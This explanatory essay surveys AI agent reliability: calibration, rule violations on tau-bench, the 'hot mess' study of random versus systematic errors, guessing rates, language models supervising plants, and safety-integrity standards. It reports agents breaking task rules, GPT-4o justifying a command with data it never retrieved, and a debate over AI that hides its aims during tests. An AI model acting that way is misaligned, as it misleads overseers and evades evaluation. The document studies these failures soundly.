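An agent that makes mistakes is easier to use safely if it can identify them. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two abilities that matter for this, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

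Calibration has improved noticeably but unevenly in recent models. On τ-bench, nearly all the agents were badly overconfident, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The researchers measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success has the higher confidence. An agent would score 0.5 by chance. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, slightly below the least accurate agent's 0.57. The highest score of any agent is 0.75.

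Suppose an operator lets an agent with 80% accuracy act alone on the half of its tasks where it is most confident, and gives the rest to people. If the agent's confidence separated successes from failures perfectly, every task it would have got wrong would go to people. If its confidence were uninformative, it would be wrong on 20% of the tasks it did alone. With a score of 0.54, its error rate on those tasks would be close to 20%.

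Customers have little protection against confident errors either. Air Canada's chatbot told a man, without indicating any doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

### Broken constraints became much rarer

Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules while doing their tasks. On τ-bench, for example, an agent must verify a customer's identity, refund the right amount and change nothing without authorisation. Another AI model, GPT-4o, read the records and rated the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1).

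The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks gets the same score. On this scale the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, but real losses vary far more. For example, Knight Capital's 2012 error cost about 60 times as much as its error in October 2011.

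The share of tasks with a violation is more informative than the combined score. It is 33% for the least accurate agent on the tracker and 1% for the most accurate. The newest models generally had far fewer violations than older ones, and most often the remaining violations were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for safety and calibration, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

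Errors can become much rarer even when the overall reliability score rises only slightly, because that score includes neither accuracy nor violations. The harm formula depends on both. If violations fall from 33% to 1% of tasks and their severity stays the same, the owner could give the agent 33 times as many tasks before expected harm exceeded its earlier level. That is a substantial benefit from competence, although an owner could easily cancel it by assigning more tasks.

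Accuracy is still a poor guide to the violation rate among the best agents. Three had accuracies between 79% and 80% but broke constraints in 1%, 3% and 6% of tasks. The test is also small. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, so by the rule of three, an agent with no observed violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task are not really independent.

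### Systematic and random errors

What an operator can do about an agent's failures depends partly on whether it fails on the same tasks every time or at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working in a programme run by Anthropic, examined how this pattern changes as models become more capable and their tasks harder. They asked whether AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

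They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the target and the system's average output. If an agent should set the level of a water tank to 5 metres, its bias is the distance between 5 metres and the average level it sets. Variance measures how much the output scatters around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, which gives the share of the error that is random.

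| Level the agent sets | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 m or 6 m, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5.2 m or 5.6 m, equally often | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 4.9 m or 5.1 m, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The second and fourth agents both have a random share of 100%, but the second makes a hundred times as much error. The random share therefore doesn't measure the amount of error, and it can even rise as a model improves. On a single pass-or-fail test, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, an agent that succeeds with probability p has a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the random share of the error is p. An agent that improves from passing 1% of the time to passing 99% of the time therefore goes from a random share of 1% to one of 99%. Hägele and colleagues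 score their programming tasks in essentially this way, one software test at a time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in various sizes. They note that they did the work in summer 2025, so these models are now all well behind the leading ones. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

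Their firmest finding is that errors become more random as models reason longer or take more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. In the longer half, a clearly larger share of the error was random, although accuracy was about the same.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. In a survey, one group of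 people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured opinions more than behaviour.

### Averaging over several attempts

Averaging repeated attempts can remove random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the tank example, averaging 16 commands from the agent that sets 4 or 6 metres would typically bring the level within about 0.25 metres of the target. The agent that always sets 6 metres would still average 6 metres.

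Majority voting can reduce an agent's errors only if they vary between attempts. Suppose two agents are each wrong 10% of the time, and an operator runs each one three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time for an agent whose errors are independent on every attempt, but still 10% of the time for one that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks. Bias acts like a common cause failure because it affects every copy of the model at once. Inconsistency makes an agent's failures harder to avoid, but it is an advantage if the operator can run the agent several times.

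Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually cannot undo an action and try again. But an operator could ask for several proposals before the agent acts and carry out only one. This would work for a choice such as whether to start a pump, but less well for long plans, because two good plans may conflict and combining half of each may be worse than following either.

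### Objections to the hot mess study

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Accidents can also result from systematic errors. Knight's router and the pump controls at Taum Sauk would have made the same mistakes again if given the same inputs, so in the study's terms their errors were pure bias. An AI without any hostile goal could fail in this way too, so the distinction between random and systematic errors is not the same as the one between accidents and hostile intent.

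Critics made a related complaint about the word "incoherence", which ordinarily describes confused thinking or a lack of purpose. By the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a superb model whose few remaining errors are random is completely incoherent, even though it could be very good at pursuing a goal. A measure that compares repeated attempts could also count useful randomness as incoherence, such as when a good poker player varies their play on purpose.

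The researchers accepted part of this. They revised the paper and its blog post, replacing "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" and making clearer that the measure concerns the makeup of errors, not their number. They still argued that the type of error matters, because a model whose mistakes differ from one attempt to the next is less likely to pursue a harmful goal consistently.

Another dispute concerned model size. One critic argued that the paper's summary overemphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments the random share of error fell or stayed the same. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that the results at least show that greater size does not reliably make errors more systematic. Both descriptions fit the data, but the researcher's claim is much weaker than the claim that larger models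 become more incoherent.

The finding about long reasoning also has a weakness. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a long chain of reasoning may be able to support more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The correlation still holds, but this possibility makes it less certain that long reasoning causes random errors.

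Critics also doubted that such experiments provide any evidence about an AI that deliberately hides its aims, because it might behave well throughout the tests and leave no consistent error to measure. Hägele and colleagues replied that consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome would count as bias, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. However, the tests can measure that bias only if the behaviour appears during them. The researchers also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

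The total error rate matters most to an operator, because the harm formula uses it whether or not the errors are random. The random share then helps the operator choose between repeating the task, which removes random errors, and finding and correcting a systematic fault.

### How often models guess

An agent can also avoid an error by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a large set of factual questions to measure how often models do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that always declines when it does not know the answer to 100% for one that never declines.

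Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for four leading models in October 2026, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds two from November. The table lists the rates alongside the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from tests of coding, science and other work.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
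| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score almost the same on the index, but Opus guesses more than four times as often when it does not know. This suggests that guessing depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions and corrected others in late October, so earlier rates are not comparable with these.

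The guessing rate is not an error rate either, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right:

share of all answers that are wrong = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

Google's Carbon got 58% of the questions right and about 4.6% wrong (0.42 × 11%). Argon, an older and weaker Google model, got 48% right and about 2.1% wrong. The share of wrong answers therefore roughly doubled between the two models, even though the share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points.

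Artificial Analysis does not report Opus's accuracy alongside these figures, but we can estimate it from the test's overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus's score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore seems to have known more than Carbon but given nearly four times as many wrong answers.

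The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives ten more right answers per hundred questions than Argon, and about two and a half more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good, and admitting ignorance does no harm, the less capable Argon is the better choice. The test covers facts recalled from memory, so an agent that can look things up may guess less. Declining to answer is also safe only if somebody else can answer the question in time.

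## Language models in the control of plants and machines

A language model can help run a water tank in three ways. As an adviser, it reads the alarms and suggests to the operator that the level sensor has stuck. As a supervisor, it changes the settings of the programmable logic controller (PLC), for example raising the target level from 5 to 6 metres before a hot day, while the PLC still runs the pump. As a direct controller, it sends the pump commands itself.

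*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) surveys research on using language models to control industrial plants, vehicles, robots and communication networks. Du and Chan found that the more directly a model acts on equipment, the less anyone can prove about the result. The strongest guarantees apply when a model works offline, for example by writing a PLC program that engineers verify before installing it.

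Language models are already used as advisers for some real equipment. At a Korean energy research institute, a plant that produces very dry air, used daily by several research groups, has a language-model assistant on a server next to it. Joo and Kim (2026) also let models act as supervisors there in live test runs, described in *Narrow and Deep*. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a feasibility test in which agents commanded a modular production system through a digital twin, a software copy that tracks the equipment's current state.

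In Du and Chan's survey, the example of a language model directly controlling a plant is a 2025 experiment with a small heated box. In robotics, models such as RT-2 (2023) turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, with essentially no formal guarantees. Researchers have shown that people can prompt robots run by language models to take unsafe physical actions.

These studies show what kinds of mistakes language models make and which checks catch them. Because they are all experiments, they cannot be used to estimate how often a model causes harm in a commercial plant.

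### Why the model usually sits above a conventional controller

A language model takes seconds to answer, but some control loops need a new command every few milliseconds. A motor controller that makes 1,000 adjustments a second would have to make 2,000 before a two-second answer arrived. The model may also give different answers to the same question. Engineers have well-established methods for proving that a conventional controller keeps a process stable, but hardly any such proofs exist for systems with a language model in the loop.

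Du and Chan therefore favour using the language model as a slow supervisor of a fast conventional controller, which is also the most common design in the work they survey. The controller keeps the process stable from moment to moment. The model sends it new settings every few seconds or minutes, and the controller uses the latest settings until new ones arrive.

Some of a language model's failures are familiar to engineers. A slow answer acts like a delayed sensor signal. A failed call acts like a lost message, after which the controller keeps its old settings. An invented value is worse, because the controller treats it as correct.

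### How far a wrong setting can change a command

Suppose a controller changes its command by at most L units for each unit of change in its settings. If the model's setting is wrong by δ, then

change in command ≤ L × |δ|

For example, a controller might raise a pump's speed by 10 percentage points for every metre the tank is below its target level, so L is 10. The right target is 5 metres.

| Target the model sends | Error | Largest change in pump speed |
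|---|---|---|
| 5.2 m | 0.2 m | 2 points |
| 6 m | 1 m | 10 points |
| 7 m | 2 m | 20 points |
| 52 m (misplaced decimal point) | 47 m | 470 points |

The limit in the last row has no effect, because the pump's speed can't change by more than 100 points. The pump would run at full speed until the tank overflowed or a float switch cut the power.

Even a small change in the command matters if it lasts. If the target is 5.2 metres instead of 5, the level will eventually settle about 0.2 metres too high. Du and Chan therefore add the condition of input-to-state stability, which means that limited disturbances move the process only a limited distance from its intended state. If this condition holds and the model's errors are also limited, the whole system stays within some distance of its intended state. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to meet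 the conditions separately.

The limit on the model's errors is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose two models each set the tank's target every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. The first is nearly always slightly wrong, by 0.08 metres on average, but almost never by more than half a metre. The second is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise sends a target of 50 metres. Its average error is 0.045 metres, so it would do better in a test of average accuracy, but it would send about 53 absurd targets a year.

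Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still frequent enough to matter. A guarantee that holds for errors below half a metre does not cover these large errors. Du and Chan regard the lack of a known limit on language models' errors as the central open problem in the field.

A simple range check can limit the error without improving the model. If software rejects any target outside 3 to 7 metres, the error in this example cannot exceed 2 metres, and a working controller will keep the tank below its 8-metre limit. The check and the controller provide this guarantee whichever model sends the targets. They can't provide it for choices such as whether to fill or drain the tank, where no error is small.

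### A greenhouse under direct control

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) let OpenAI's GPT-4o control a miniature greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres, with a living plant inside. GPT-4o set the heater's power and switched the fan on or off. Some versions of the controller used only the prompt, while others looked up earlier runs in a database or tested possible commands on a prediction model. All of them could follow a changing target temperature.

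*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, by the same researchers, compared these versions with other methods. Model predictive control, a conventional method that calculates the best next commands from a mathematical model, had the lowest average temperature error. The language-model versions varied widely. The best one followed the target about as well as the conventional method but used the heater and fan more. The temperature sensor was accurate only to within half a degree, so the ranking is uncertain. The language model needed less expertise to set up, and an operator could change its priorities with a sentence in the prompt.

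The researchers measured the average temperature error, not the share of commands that were wrong. In one clear failure they describe, the model was supposed to warm the box from 28.4 to 31 degrees using data from an earlier run. It retrieved the run's start and end times but never its temperatures or commands. It then set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which draws in cooler air, and cited "historical data" as the reason.

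No automatic check stopped this command, and the mistake is visible only in the log. A range check would have passed it, because both settings were allowed. Rasheed and colleagues suggest requiring the database to return at least one row of data before any action.

That rule would not catch every unsupported choice. In a run that the researchers present as a success, the target was 30 degrees, and the prediction model forecast 30.08 degrees at full heat and 28.93 degrees at 80%. The log records 80% as the closest to 30, and GPT-4o chose it, explaining that full heat might overshoot the target. GPT-4o had both forecasts and either misread them or gave far too much weight to an overshoot of less than a tenth of a degree.

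The model fully controlled the heater and fan, but the heater's maximum power was 100 watts. The same mistakes would matter much more in a large chemical reactor. Rasheed and colleagues leave hard safety checks to future work.

### Fixed limits on a real plant

Joo and Kim's dry-air plant had such checks. In the live runs, the agents could change settings, but a conventional PLC ran the equipment. Every command first had to pass through a fixed program, which checked that:

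- the setting was on a list of those the agent could change
- the new value was within the permitted range
- no person had changed anything recently
- the change was not too large, too soon after the last one, or over the hourly and cumulative limits.

The program then sent the value to the plant, read it back and recorded the command, including any it had refused.

The agents brought the process into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 43%. Missing the target does not necessarily cause damage, and the limits applied whether or not the agent succeeded.

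Such limits don't ensure that a permitted change is sensible, which depends on how well the agent understands the plant. Joo and Kim tested this understanding separately on nine tasks from the plant's records, four of them based on real incidents. When given a description of the plant, including its sensors' known faults, the four models they tested avoided the most tempting mistake in each task about 20 percentage points more often than without it. The smallest model's overall score rose as much as the largest model's, although the largest was about 80 times its size.

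The agents used lessons from past operation when the researchers included those lessons in the prompt, but seldom when they had to search the plant's journal for them. Similarly, an agent at Taum Sauk might never have opened the emails about the bent sensor pipe, even if it had access to them.

### Plans tested in simulation before execution

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used a language model to recover from equipment faults. Conventional software identifies the fault and passes the diagnosis to the model. The model chooses an operating state to aim for, then the valves, pumps or settings needed to reach it. A simulator runs the plan, and fixed rules accept or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it reaches the limit on attempts without an accepted plan, a predetermined safety response takes over.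 The model can only propose actions, so it has less authority than GPT-4o had in the greenhouse.

The June 2026 tests used only simulations of a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor, with ten runs per fault for each of two small OpenAI models.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successful runs | GPT-4o-mini, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
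| Tanks: blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouling that reduces cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |
| Total out of 80 | 78 | 64 |

The failure rates are therefore 2.5% and 20%, but these are failures to rescue the process, not accidents. In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the predetermined response took over, even if the plant kept operating.

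The totals also don't show how much the checks contributed. On the tanks, GPT-4.1-mini never needed a correction. The published correction rates imply that the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, completed only about five of its 50 fault runs without a rejected plan. Checking and retrying raised its successes to 41.

Retrying helped little when the model misunderstood the problem. None of the GPT-4o-mini runs that needed a correction recovered when the cooling valve was stuck. In 71 of 184 activations with the weakened pump on the tanks, the model switched on all the equipment it needed but also some it should have left off. A list of the equipment permitted in each operating state would have blocked these mistakes without a simulation.

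Models that tune controllers need similar checks. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), language models chose how strongly conventional controllers should react, and a simulation tested each choice. Their final settings were acceptable for 75–89% of 100 simpler processes and 77–79% of 100 more complex ones. The paper concludes that the results do not establish readiness for real plants and that industrial users should keep the validation step.

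A simulator is a less independent protection layer than it appears. The plant in the fault-recovery tests was itself simulated, so the results don't measure how often the simulator would approve a plan that fails on real equipment. If the simulator assumes that a valve closes in two seconds but the real one takes twenty, it will misjudge plans that depend on how fast the valve closes.

Each retry also gives a bad plan another chance of approval. If the check wrongly accepts one bad plan in 100, the chance that at least one passes is about 5% after five bad plans (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 18% after 20. The model also receives the reason each plan failed, which may help it find a good plan or a flaw in the check, much as Lohn's learning attackers improve with each attempt.

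*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) points out that rule-based checks require almost no computation, so a system can retry many times. But the number of retries should also depend on how often the check is wrong.

### Deciding when to restart a process

A wrong decision to stop a process can be harmful too. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to restart equipment when it suspects an intruder. The agent, which is not a language model, learned by trial and error in a simulation. They then tested it on a software replica of an industrial network with two water tanks, but it has not run a real plant.

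Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It can do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything at once. A reset removes the intruder's access but can interrupt operation.

The researchers assigned a cost to each outcome. A tank process that the intruder has corrupted costs 10 points per 30-second period, and resetting it costs 3. They compared the agent with a simple rule that resets a tank process once the expected cost of corruption exceeds the cost of a reset:

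10 × probability of corruption > 3

The rule therefore triggers a reset when the probability exceeds 30%. At that threshold, seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process. This may be sensible for a tank that can stand idle for a few minutes. If the penalty for a reset were 8 points, perhaps because the pump cools a reactor, the threshold would be 80%.

The trained agent did better than this rule in simulation. In tests on the replica, its total costs were close to those of an agent that could see everything the intruder did. But Le and Stadler report total costs, not the share of resets that were unnecessary, so their results give no error rate for the harm formula. Nothing else checked the agent's decisions. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent also relies on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender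 may not have.

Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work. One limit would be to let the agent reset only one tank at a time without approval. A false alarm could then interrupt only half of the process, but a real intruder might keep control of the other half for longer.

### Faults that nobody planned for

The best argument for giving a model more authority is that fixed rules cover only the faults somebody foresaw. When an unforeseen fault occurs, a conventional system may have no better option than to shut down. Vyas and colleagues argue in their tutorial that a language model could work out a recovery from the plant's diagrams, procedures and operating limits, as an experienced operator would.

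In the reactor tests, the controller opened the cooling valve further as fouling reduced the cooling, but the temperature kept rising. The language model then proposed a lower inflow of chemicals so that the reaction produced less heat, and the reactor kept running at reduced output. A fixed rule could do the same, but only if an engineer had thought of it beforehand.

Suppose a plant has ten unfamiliar faults a year, and each causes a shutdown costing $200,000. A model that rescues the process in seven of them saves $1.4 million. In the other three it proposes a harmful plan, and the checks miss one harmful plan in 100. The plant then carries out 0.03 harmful plans a year, so the model is worth using if the average damage from such a plan is below about $47 million. If the checks miss one in ten, the limit falls to $4.7 million. A more competent model raises the limit because it rescues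 more processes and proposes fewer harmful plans. Rescue is also worth more where shutting down is dangerous.

The tests don't show that current models can do this with a fault that is new to the plant's engineers. The simulator already contained the fault, and the models received the diagnosis along with it. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can check plans only against faults that someone has modelled. The check on a model's plans is therefore weakest for unfamiliar faults, where a capable model could help most. An operator could still let the model act alone on steps that are safe under any plausible diagnosis, such as reducing the inflow to this reactor, and require approval for the rest.

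## How safety engineering ties permission to failure rate and severity

Safety engineers decided what automatic systems may do long before anyone proposed using language models in control rooms. They start from the worst outcome a failure could credibly cause and decide how often they could tolerate it. They then ask for evidence that the system fails less often than that. They require far more evidence for a controller that can flood a street than for one that can only spoil a batch of paint, even if both run the same program.

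IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety systems built from electrical equipment and computers. It grades safety functions, such as cutting a pump's power when a tank is nearly full, by four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the failure-rate ranges for each level, as listed by the instrument maker PR electronics. The first range is for functions needed at most about once a year, and the second is for functions in frequent or constant use. The last column gives the number of error-free trials needed to show a failure rate below the upper end of the first range, using the rule of three (3/p trials for a rate below p).

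| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

Engineers often choose the level with a chart called a risk graph. The one in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* is based on how bad the consequences would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm and how likely the event is. For the worst combination, the graph indicates that a single safety system is not enough.

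Engineers can also calculate the level. Suppose a town will accept one overflow of its water tank in 5,000 years, and the tank's ordinary controller makes a dangerous error once in ten years. The backup cut-off may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2. If the town installs an AI controller that makes a dangerous error once a year, the cut-off may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. The AI's competence affects the calculation only through its error rate.

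IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical plants and other process industries, limits how far an owner may rely on ordinary controls. Unless those controls meet the requirements for a safety system, the owner may not assume that they fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). An owner who counts them as a protection layer may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. An AI controller that actually made only one dangerous error a century would therefore get no more credit than a decent programmable logic controller. The limit is reasonable even for a good controller, because staff change ordinary controls often and sometimes carelessly, as they did at the Taum Sauk reservoir.

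Aviation uses the same logic with stricter numbers. Engineers classify a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The usual limits are one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The catastrophic limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so an aircraft with a hundred possible catastrophic failures could meet it and crash once in 10 million hours. US guidance also calls for a fail-safe design in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

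### Why testing cannot show the lowest failure rates

A laboratory that tests a shutdown valve every ten minutes can complete 30,000 demands in about seven months, but a plant that needs the valve once a year would take 30,000 years to gather the same evidence. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures would take three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them.

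One might object that software has no failure rate, because it does not wear out and is either right or wrong. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reply that the outside world supplies a program's inputs more or less at random, so a program with a rare fault also fails at random. If it receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, then

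chance of failure in t hours = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ K × t × p

A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second gets 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, p, the chance of failure on each input, must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that a program this reliable would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

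Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Each bug is harder to find than the one before, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

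Testing can establish reliability much more easily for slow systems, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge. Suppose a language model changes a plant's settings six times an hour, and the owner wants fewer than one dangerous error in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 1.8 million error-free decisions. At two seconds each, one computer could run them in six weeks. However, somebody would have to supply 1.8 million realistic situations and establish which decisions were dangerous, and the model would have to stay the same afterwards.

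Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through what an assessor is entitled to believe. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program then runs for t hours without failing,

chance of a further s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has only an even chance of completing another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours, unless there is other evidence that the program is reliable.

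### What other evidence can add

One possible way to lower a system's failure rate is diversity, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system fails roughly once in 100 million hours.

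Programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult, though. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, the three-version system above could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing cannot rule out rarer joint failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. Voting may still make the system much safer, but nobody can reliably measure by how much.

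A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, however rare, but it doesn't show that the specification is right. The program at Taum Sauk stopped the pumps at the specified reading, and a proof would have confirmed that it would always do so.

Simple programs are easier to prove correct and to test thoroughly, which is a good reason to put a simple backup behind a complicated controller. Suppose the controller fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers judge that the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in 10 million. This holds even if the two programs would fail on the same inputs, because a backup without faults never fails. But the one in 1,000 figure is a judgement, which engineers could hardly make about a neural network.

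Operating history costs less to collect than test results because users generate it, but it is evidence of reliability only if future inputs resemble past ones. Knight Capital's old trading code went seven years without an incident because no order activated it.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, objects to giving up on measurement altogether. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a figure, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This fits the calculations above, which rule out testing for a failure rate of one in a billion hours but not one in 1,000 demands.

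IEC 61508 handles software mainly by regulating how people write it. According to the software company itemis, the failure-rate targets for each safety integrity level (SIL) apply to random hardware failures. For faults in specifications and programs, the standard instead requires stricter methods of design and checking as the level rises. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. A SIL 4 label on a program is therefore mainly evidence of careful work, and only weak evidence of a particular failure rate.

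Butler and Finelli expected major disasters to become more frequent unless design and checking methods changed a great deal. By 2019, airliners depended heavily on software and had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, which suggests that careful methods, backups and pilots together work better than Butler and Finelli feared. The figure comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in which experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities examined how a dangerous design had passed despite those methods.

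### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already steeply raised. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

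Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and in March 2016 decided to extend it to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes its development from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". In the two crashes that followed, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second for nine or ten seconds at a time, or roughly 2.5 degrees. If the pilots moved the stabilizer back and the sensor still showed a large angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

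Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it expected more work for the pilots or less control, but not the loss of the aircraft. It reconsidered the rating after the 2016 change. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. But the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer. A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing did not simulate that combination.

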